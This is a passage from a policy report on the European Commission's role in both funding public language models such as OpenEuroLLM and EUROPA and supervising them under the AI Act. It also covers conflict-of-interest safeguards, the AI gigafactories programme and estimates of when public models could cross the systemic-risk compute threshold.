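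The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. One of them, Excellence in AI and Robotics, supports and funds research, according to EUbusiness' *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The compliance unit helps with investigations and administers sanctions, while the AI Safety unit studies systemic risks and ways to test for them.

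The table follows the two lines upwards for OpenEuroLLM.

| | Funding | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Excellence in AI and Robotics, for AI research in general | Compliance and AI Safety |
| Legal instrument | grant agreement | request, evaluation or decision under the AI Act |
| Other party | Charles University, as coordinator | Charles University, as the likely provider |
| Director | head of the AI Office | head of the AI Office |
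| Department | DG CONNECT | DG CONNECT |
| Commissioner | Henna Virkkunen | Henna Virkkunen |

The Commission signs this kind of grant on the EU's behalf. In the Commission's *Grant Agreement* for a health project, for example, the coordinator signs the agreement and receives all the payments, while the other partners join by signing an accession form. As coordinator, Charles University could therefore receive money from one part of DG CONNECT and a formal request for information from another.

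OpenEuroLLM's grant almost certainly came from a 2024 call that budgeted €25 million for an open-source European foundation model. The call is the only language-model topic in the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024) that matches the grant's year and type, as given in Ramírez Sánchez's *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (2025). Outside experts help judge the bids, so officials do not choose the winner alone.

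The call's cover names a unit in DG CONNECT's resources directorate, outside the AI Office, which suggests some administrative distance. But the AI directorate's policy unit is named on another Digital Europe call from the same month. The head of that directorate, Lucilla Sioli, also leads the AI Office, according to the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. It is unclear which unit manages OpenEuroLLM's grant from day to day.

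EuroLLM has looser ties to the AI Office than OpenEuroLLM does. Its EU money comes from Horizon Europe and the European Research Council, whose grants a separate executive agency manages. The AI Office therefore has less of its reputation at stake in EuroLLM.

The supervisors and the developers also draw on the same budget, so spending on tests competes with spending on models when money is short. Under the European Commission's decision, the Office's operating costs come from "Specific Objective 2", the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme. The call behind OpenEuroLLM's grant cites the same objective.

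Computing time comes from EuroHPC, a separate legal body. The Commission sits on its governing board with the participating states, under the statutes in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), so it has a say in computing as well as funding. Four supercomputing centres, including those in Barcelona and Jülich, are also beneficiaries of the OpenEuroLLM grant, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*.

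### What could go wrong

Suppose the AI Safety unit tested a chat version of Prelude and found that it gave real help with a serious cyberattack. The finding would go to a director who is also responsible for promoting European AI, and then to a commissioner whose department had paid for the model. Someone could favour the model without suppressing the finding, by asking for another round of tests or by talking privately with the developers instead of opening a formal evaluation. Each step might be reasonable by itself, so the favouritism would be hard to detect.

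The Commission's own publicity makes an unfavourable finding more awkward. An EU funding portal, the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, promises that OpenEuroLLM will ensure compliance with the AI Act, which the AI Office is supposed to check. On another site, the Commission says that Dragon, a 3.6-billion-parameter model, matches the quality of leading models with a third of the computing power (*Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*).

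The Commission has more at stake in EUROPA, a planned open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is to build. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), Commissioner Virkkunen said the project would show that Europe "can match the best". She also announced the AI Office's first requests for information. If EUROPA broke the rules, her department would have to act against a project she had presented as a European success.

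Competitors that pay for their own computing time may doubt that the Commission will be as strict with a model it subsidises. The AI Office has already questioned companies that had not published a training-data summary. If EuroLLM-22B's provider has not published one either, a simple test of equal treatment is whether the Office sends it the same questions.

The double role could also make the AI Office too harsh. Officials who expect accusations of favouritism might pursue a university over a minor gap in its paperwork to prove their independence. That would be unfair to the university and a poor use of a small staff.

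For now, the concern about funded models is structural, since the conflict-of-interest disputes on record are mostly about companies. In June 2025 two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about consultancies that had helped the Commission with the Code of Practice (Euronews, 2025). A year later the Commission had to explain its safeguards for Jim Hagemann Snabe, its envoy for industrial AI, who sat on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026).

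Some evidence also suggests that economic aims affect enforcement in general. According to Uuk, The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. The delay would benefit every provider, including American ones, so it does not show that the Commission favours public models. But it makes it harder to assume that the Commission's role in promoting AI has no influence on its role in supervising it.

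### How well the existing safeguards work

Different Commission units do the funding and the supervising, which helps because an engineer in the AI Safety unit has no grant of her own to defend. However, the decision that created the AI Office contains no rule to keep the two groups apart, and it provides for staffing the Office with officials already working in DG CONNECT. Someone who managed AI grants one year could therefore be supervising models the next, including ones she had funded.

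The EU courts offer better protection when the Commission is too harsh than when it is too lenient. A university fined by the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to cancel the fine. But if the Commission decides not to investigate, there may be no decision to challenge, and a competitor or worried citizen would struggle to show that the inaction affected them directly enough to bring a case.

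The Ombudsman can investigate such inaction as poor administration, but cannot force the Commission to act. The European Court of Auditors can check whether a project met the conditions of its grant. It usually does this after the Commission has spent the money, and it does not test language models.

The Scientific Panel is the most useful outside check because it can issue alerts about any general-purpose model. Its members must be independent of every AI provider throughout their term, according to the European Commission's (2025) call for candidates. If Charles University is Prelude's provider, this rule would probably exclude the university's researchers. The panel loses some expertise on public models as a result, but the rule prevents developers from judging their own work.

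The panel is less independent of the Commission, which selected its members, provides its administrative support through the AI Office, and can ignore its alerts. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest on the panel rather than just manage them. It was concerned with industry ties, but its argument applies equally to researchers who depend on Commission grants. Excluding them as well might leave very few European experts to choose from.

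For now, the best reply to concerns about bias is that the funded models are weak. Prelude used about a twentieth of the compute at which the systemic-risk duties begin, so there is little for a biased supervisor to overlook. But this defence will weaken if the Commission's funding produces stronger models. The Commission wants EUROPA to perform at the forefront of global AI, and the developers will get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

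### What a grant can require before the law does

The Commission can also use a grant agreement to require systemic-risk tests of a model of any size, which it cannot do under the AI Act. The agreement can require the tests before release and give officials access to unpublished results. Because the developer accepts these terms in return for funding, the Commission does not have to prove a breach or designate the model as posing systemic risk.

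The European Commission's 2024 call partly did this by asking applicants to test the performance, transparency and security of the "deployable model" in line with the future AI Act. One of its seven suggested measures of success was validation of the model's safety. Most of the others concerned scale or performance. They included the amount of computing power used in pretraining, which the Commission, as supervisor, treats as a sign of risk when it is large.

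The criteria for choosing a winner were relevance, implementation and impact. Safety was not a separate criterion, although bids had to go through an ethics review and the technical experts were to assess the robustness of any AI system involved.

Because the condition uses the word "deployable" and Prelude is only a base model, the consortium can argue that the safety check is not due until it finishes the instruction-tuned version. But anyone can download the base model, instruction-tune it and deploy the result. A clearer condition would require tests before each public release.

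OpenEuroLLM's published schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, lists 11 items, mostly datasets, models and reports. None is a safety test or an arrangement for the AI Office to examine a model before release. The closest is an evaluation report on "multilingual and regulatory aspects", due on 31 January 2028. The first models were due 18 months earlier and the final ones are due the same day, so the report can do little to influence any of them.

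OpenEuroLLM's website lists AI safety among the subjects on which the consortium wants to publish more results in every official EU language. Hajic, the coordinator, has presented a plan to release models based on their evaluation results. The consortium could add a safety test to that process without changing its schedule. The signed grant agreement may contain further conditions, since the call and the list of deliverables only summarize what the partners promised.

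The Commission may already have a contractual right to see unpublished results. The call provides for access to results "for policy purposes". A clause from one EU agreement, reproduced in Law Insider's *Access Rights to Results*, gives EU institutions free access to results for developing, implementing or monitoring EU policies. If OpenEuroLLM's agreement has a similar clause, the Commission could probably ask for internal safety scores, though it is less clear whether the AI Office could use them in an enforcement case.

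The Commission also has weaker sanctions under a grant than under the Act. It normally pays about 80% of the grant near the start. It can reduce the final amount if the developers do not keep their promises, but by then the model's weights may be public. Most of its influence as a funder ends with the project, while people can keep using the model for years.

The terms for EUROPA could be stricter, because the model is meant to be far more capable. According to DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, applicants had to commit to complying with the AI Act. This commitment adds little, since the Act would apply anyway. A commitment to let outside evaluators test the model before its release would add much more.

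### Ways to separate the roles

An independent EU agency for AI would be the most thorough remedy, because it could publish a damaging report without asking the department that had paid for the model. The United States set a precedent in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

But the EU would first have to amend the AI Act, which reserves enforcement of the model rules for the Commission. EU case law also limits how much discretion an agency can have, so the Commission might keep the final decision on fines or recalls. Setting up the agency would take years and could divide an AI Safety unit that is already small. That is hard to justify for supervising a few weak public models, though it would be easier if the EU regularly funded models in the stricter tier.

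**Mandatory external evaluators** would be quicker to introduce, because the Commission could write the requirement into its next call. A full evaluation, estimated earlier at 72 person-weeks, would cost €288,000 if specialists cost €100 an hour and worked 40 hours a week. That is just over 1% of the €25 million call. A small model might need only a screening test, which would cost far less.

The funder should not choose the evaluator, because that would recreate the conflict of interest. The Scientific Panel could choose the evaluator from a list of qualified organisations, and the evaluator could send its report to the panel, the AI Office and the developer at the same time. The grant should include separate funding for the test, so that developers do not have to choose between safety work and another training run.

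Rules separating the Commission's funding staff from its supervisory staff are the cheapest option. The Commission could bar anyone who selected or managed a grant from assessing the resulting model for a few years afterwards. It could also require the AI Safety unit to keep a written record whenever a senior official delays or changes a finding about a funded model. The European Central Bank sets interest rates and supervises banks, and the law requires it to keep the staff for each task under separate reporting lines.

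Such rules would make interference easier to trace, but they would not remove the conflict at the top, because both lines would still report to the director or the commissioner. The Commission could adopt them by revising its 2024 decision, without new legislation.

The European Parliament has proposed a more modest measure, an AI observatory to help parliamentary committees assess AI laws. It is part of a resolution on AI in EU institutions that Parliament passed by 405 votes to 133 in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026)). Committees could use the observatory to ask whether funded and unfunded providers get the same treatment. But it is to be budget-neutral (*MEPs propose an Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), so it is unlikely to employ people who can test models. Parliament also has mixed aims,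 since the same resolution calls for EU institutions to give priority to European AI tools.

The Commission should start with external evaluators and internal rules, which it can introduce while the funded models are still fairly harmless. It should apply these to EUROPA first. EUROPA's developers need public computing time to train the model, so the Commission has far more influence over the terms now than it will have once the weights are public.

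## AI gigafactories and publicly trained systemic-risk models

The EU plans up to seven AI gigafactories, computing sites that could eventually train a model past the systemic-risk threshold in days. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking will not choose the builders before early 2027. A publicly trained model could cross the threshold sooner, because Europe's existing supercomputers are large enough.

### Where the programme stands

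The legal basis for AI gigafactories is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), adopted in January 2026. It caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match that contribution. Private consortia cover the rest, including the running costs. Each site needs at least €4–5 billion of investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

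The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time over five years once a site opens, which guarantees the builders a customer. They will not pay for construction. The tender covers two sizes of site and measures capacity in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100.

| Per site | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
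| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

Only the funding for the opening phase, about €1 billion in total, is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget. EuroHPC expects the public money to attract more than €20 billion of private investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

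EuroHPC's call for AI gigafactory tenders opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that EuroHPC had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. EuroHPC then gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The absence of bids three weeks before the first deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often file large bids late. An earlier informal round drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

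Some bidders have announced their plans:

- Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with one in Sweden, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported.
- Portugal is backing a site at Sines with up to €200 million for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That is the national share required for a large site.
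- Polarise (2026), a German cloud company, said it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

A winning consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to open its site. If EuroHPC signs the first contracts in spring 2027, the first sites should open by autumn 2028. Once the money for expansion is available, a consortium has 12 months to reach full size. A site with 100,000 chips is therefore unlikely before 2029, unless private investors pay for an earlier expansion, which the tender allows.

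### Who may use the sites

Users of the EU's share of computing time must be based in a member state or an associated country. Access is free for public bodies, for companies doing EU-funded research and for smaller companies' own innovation projects. The regulation also lets EuroHPC give free time to projects building open "frontier" models, and it would choose these projects through an EU-wide competition.

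The operators sell the remaining capacity commercially, including to customers outside Europe. Hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, may rent blocks of capacity and run their own services on them. The tender exempts those services from the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the site.

Operators must screen every user of a site, including the hyperscalers' own customers. If a deal with a non-EU entity might threaten the EU's interests or security, a body made up of the Commission and the member states that fund the site must approve it first. The screening covers who the user is, not what the user's model can do. Neither the regulation's access rules nor the tender's award criteria require a user to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing it.

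The tender requires each project to comply with the AI Act, but this adds no duty to test for systemic risk in models below the systemic-risk tier. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* says that AI developed at the sites will follow EU safety standards, but turning this into a test requires a specific procedure. The tender's ready-made AI services are to include guardrails and tools for auditing compliance. These would help a town hall that uses an existing model, but they would not show whether a new model can break into a company network.

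### How long it takes to reach the threshold

The time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP is

time = 10^25 / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training actually achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. With 100,000 such chips at 40% utilisation, the time is

10^25 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. The 1,024 older chips used to train Prelude 9B have a peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second each. At the same utilisation they would need about two and a half years.

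The next table uses half the utilisation to show how much the result depends on it. Very large clusters often lose time to broken chips and moving data between machines, so 40% may be optimistic for a new site.

| Chips | Time at 40% utilisation | Time at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 on Leonardo, as for Prelude | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 4,096 on Alps, as for Apertus 1.0 | 71 days | 141 days |
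| 10,000, a tenth of a full-size large gigafactory | 29 days | 58 days |
| 24,000, all of JUPITER in Germany | 12 days | 24 days |
| 40,000, a large gigafactory at opening | 7 days | 14 days |
| 100,000, a large gigafactory after expansion | 3 days | 6 days |

The figure for JUPITER uses EuroHPC's estimate that the machine is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s. Europe therefore already has a public supercomputer that could train a model past the threshold in under a month, if one project had the whole machine. The gigafactories would make such runs routine. They would matter more if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size would take about four months on JUPITER and about 29 days at a full-size large gigafactory.

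Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million GPU hours at 40% utilisation. At €2 per hour, that costs about €14 million, a little more than Spain's initial investment in ALIA. Public funders can therefore afford to cross the systemic-risk threshold without a gigafactory, although staff, data and failed experiments add to the cost.

### The larger models that Europe plans

EUROPA, the planned open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters, is the most likely public model to reach the stricter tier by design. Its consortium won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June 2026. The challenge called for an open-weight model with a modular design, such as a mixture of experts, that could outperform the world's best, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A private company had to lead the bid and show experience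 with models of more than 100 billion parameters.

The number of tokens needed to cross the threshold depends on how many of EUROPA's parameters are active for each token, because only those count in the compute estimate. The table shows several possibilities and includes other planned models.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EUROPA, if all parameters are active | 400 billion | 4.2 trillion |
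| EUROPA, if a quarter are active | 100 billion | 17 trillion |
| EUROPA, if a tenth are active | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| Apertus 2.0, if it has 70 billion parameters and starts from scratch | 70 billion | 24 trillion |
| OpenEuroLLM's 32B model | 32 billion | 52 trillion |

If trained on as many tokens as Apertus 1.5 (17 trillion), EUROPA would cross the threshold only with at least about a quarter of its parameters active. Many mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, activate a smaller share. EUROPA could therefore be several times larger than any current public model and stay below the threshold.

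EUROPA's full computing award, 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity, is also probably just enough to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in a year. At 40% utilisation, this would require EuroHPC's machines to be equivalent to about 32,000 H100s in total. JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 together are equivalent to roughly 28,500, and EuroHPC has other machines.

That is not much compute for a model that is supposed to beat the best in the world. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, probably took more than three times as much. If EUROPA did match the leading models, it would belong in the stricter tier however much compute it used.

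The consortium's leader, Domyn, also has its own supercomputer, Colosseum, with close to 6,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Next Web's *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the machine could provide more than 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

Domyn also pretrained its Colosseum-355B model at this scale, on 11 trillion tokens and then another 2 trillion. If all 355 billion parameters are active, that took about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold. Europe's first public model above the threshold may therefore come from a company that has already trained a private one.

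In May 2026, members of the European Parliament called for something more ambitious during a debate on Anthropic's Mythos model. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, wanted "equivalent firepower", and Alessandro Ciriani, an Italian Conservative, asked for advanced European models, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). Leïla Chaibi of The Left wanted investment in companies such as Mistral AI, though this would probably produce a private model. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that existing laws could deal with the risks but that Europe must also strengthen its own capabilities.

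These calls specified no parameter count or budget, so nobody can calculate when such a model would cross the compute threshold. But a European equivalent of Mythos would have the offensive cyber abilities that the Code of Practice treats as a systemic risk. Elena Kountoura of The Left said in the same debate that models with such abilities must not be freely accessible without supervision. EUROPA's terms, however, require open weights. If the EU wants a public model that is very capable and open, it needs to decide before training which test results would stop the release.

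### Who the provider would be

Training a model at a gigafactory does not make it a public model. The public pays for only part of the site, and most customers will rent capacity at commercial prices. The table applies the report's definition of a public model and the AI Act's definition of a provider to some likely cases.

| Case | Public or private model | Likely provider |
|---|---|---|
| The EUROPA consortium trains mainly on EuroHPC machines | public | Domyn, as coordinator |
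| A university consortium uses the EU's free hours | public | the coordinator |
| A start-up trains mainly on the EU's free hours | public | the start-up |
| Mistral rents capacity at a gigafactory | private | Mistral |
| A hyperscaler's customer trains a model on rented chips | private | the customer |

The site operator is not the provider in any of these cases. The Commission does not become the provider by buying computing time either, although it could if it commissioned a model and released it as its own.

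If Domyn did most of the training on Colosseum with its own money, EUROPA would become a private model that had won a public prize. The AI Act's duties would be the same, but the Commission would have less influence over the terms, since it could no longer withhold most of the computing time.

Having a company as the provider also changes who deals with the AI Office. Domyn can keep the same legal and safety staff after the project ends, which is harder for a university on a fixed grant. But it also has a commercial interest in releasing the model quickly. About 90% of its recent $1.1 billion funding round was debt, so delays may be expensive.

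### What could prevent it

The public share of a gigafactory must serve many users. At a large site, the EU and the member states will together spend about €400 million over the first five years. At €2 per GPU hour, this buys 40 million GPU hours a year, about 11% of the site's capacity at opening. The tender initially reserves 40% of this time for ready-made AI services, which leaves 24 million hours a year for training and other development work.

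One training run that reached the threshold would use about 29% of those 24 million hours. That is a large share for one project when universities, ministries and start-ups across several countries also want time, but a government that considered the model a priority could justify it. The number of hours is based on a guessed price, and would be lower if managed services cost more than bare chips.

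Large training runs also need thousands of chips at once. Under the tender, operators are asked to provide a single undivided block of chips for exceptionally heavy work, but only on a "best-efforts" basis. An operator whose main tenants have contracts for guaranteed capacity may have trouble finding 10,000 free chips for a month.

The operators will depend on those tenants. In the first part of its evaluation, EuroHPC gives financial feasibility 40% of the weight and impact on Europe 20%. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the tenants will probably include the American companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. The paper is concerned with European independence, but reliance on large tenants could also limit access for public models. A site that can fill its capacity with one large customer has little commercial reason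 to keep space free for a university consortium.

People and data are also scarce. Few European teams have trained a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and the AI Office and the national evaluation bodies want to hire from the same field. A sparse version of EUROPA would need 42 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, more than twice as many as Apertus 1.5 was trained on. Developers can repeat text or generate more, but there is little new text in Maltese or Irish to collect.

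Funding after 2027 is the largest uncertainty for the gigafactories. The expansion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, national contributions and the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. In The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), 59 European scientists and business leaders ask for a dedicated AI allocation in that budget and warn that anything left out will not exist before 2035. The signatories want the money, so they have reason to stress the urgency, but according to the tender, four-fifths of the planned EU funding is not yet secure.

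None of these obstacles rules out a public model above 10^25 FLOP. Domyn and the Apertus team could both get enough computing power without a gigafactory. At least one public model is more likely than not to cross the threshold by the end of 2028. A public model that rivals the best commercial ones by then is much less likely, because it would need far more computing power than EUROPA's award provides, and the leading companies' models will have improved.

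### Whether the AI Office would be ready

The next table shows the possible dates for models and sites alongside the AI Office's planned growth. It assumes that EUROPA's year of computing time starts by the end of 2026 and that EuroHPC signs the first gigafactory contracts in spring 2027.

| Period | Models and computing sites | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | EUROPA could finish pretraining; Apertus 2.0 is due | about 40 more staff, if the EU's 2027 budget pays for them |
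| by autumn 2028 | the first gigafactories could open | the 2027 recruits have about a year's experience, if they stay |
| 2029 or later | gigafactories could reach full size | outside experts want at least 160 staff supervising models by 2030 |

The first public systemic-risk model could therefore arrive in the same year as the new staff, before many of them have evaluated any model. One such model would be manageable, because a full evaluation takes 72 person-weeks and six specialists could finish it in about three months if their managers could spare them from work on commercial models.

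The gigafactories could greatly increase the number of models awaiting evaluation. If all the public hours available for development at the seven sites went to training runs of exactly 10^25 FLOP, the sites could train about 16 models a year when they open. The AI Safety unit could evaluate about 15 a year if its technical staff did nothing else. Users will spend most of the public hours on smaller jobs, so far fewer public models will exceed the threshold. But private tenants will have several times as much capacity, and their models will need supervision too.

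Faster training also gives the Commission less warning. A large gigafactory built to full size could finish a training run that reaches the systemic-risk threshold in three days, so a developer that decided late to extend a run could finish it before the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. Officials would then have only the time left before release to test the model.

EuroHPC's access rules could give the AI Office earlier warning of large training runs. Its governing board sets the conditions for using the EU's computing time, so it could require any project planning a run above, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP to notify the AI Office when applying for that time and to pay for an external evaluation before release. The full evaluation, estimated earlier at €288,000, would add about 2% to the €14 million computing cost of a threshold run. Public evaluation bodies could also use the free computing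 hours for their own tests.

These conditions would cover only the EU's share of each site, although member states could copy them for the hours they buy. The operators' usage records could still help the AI Office check what private tenants declare. The regulation already requires a report by 31 January each year on how the EU's hours were used in the previous year. A model trained in February could be on the market for months before that report appeared, so the AI Office would need figures on large runs as they happen.
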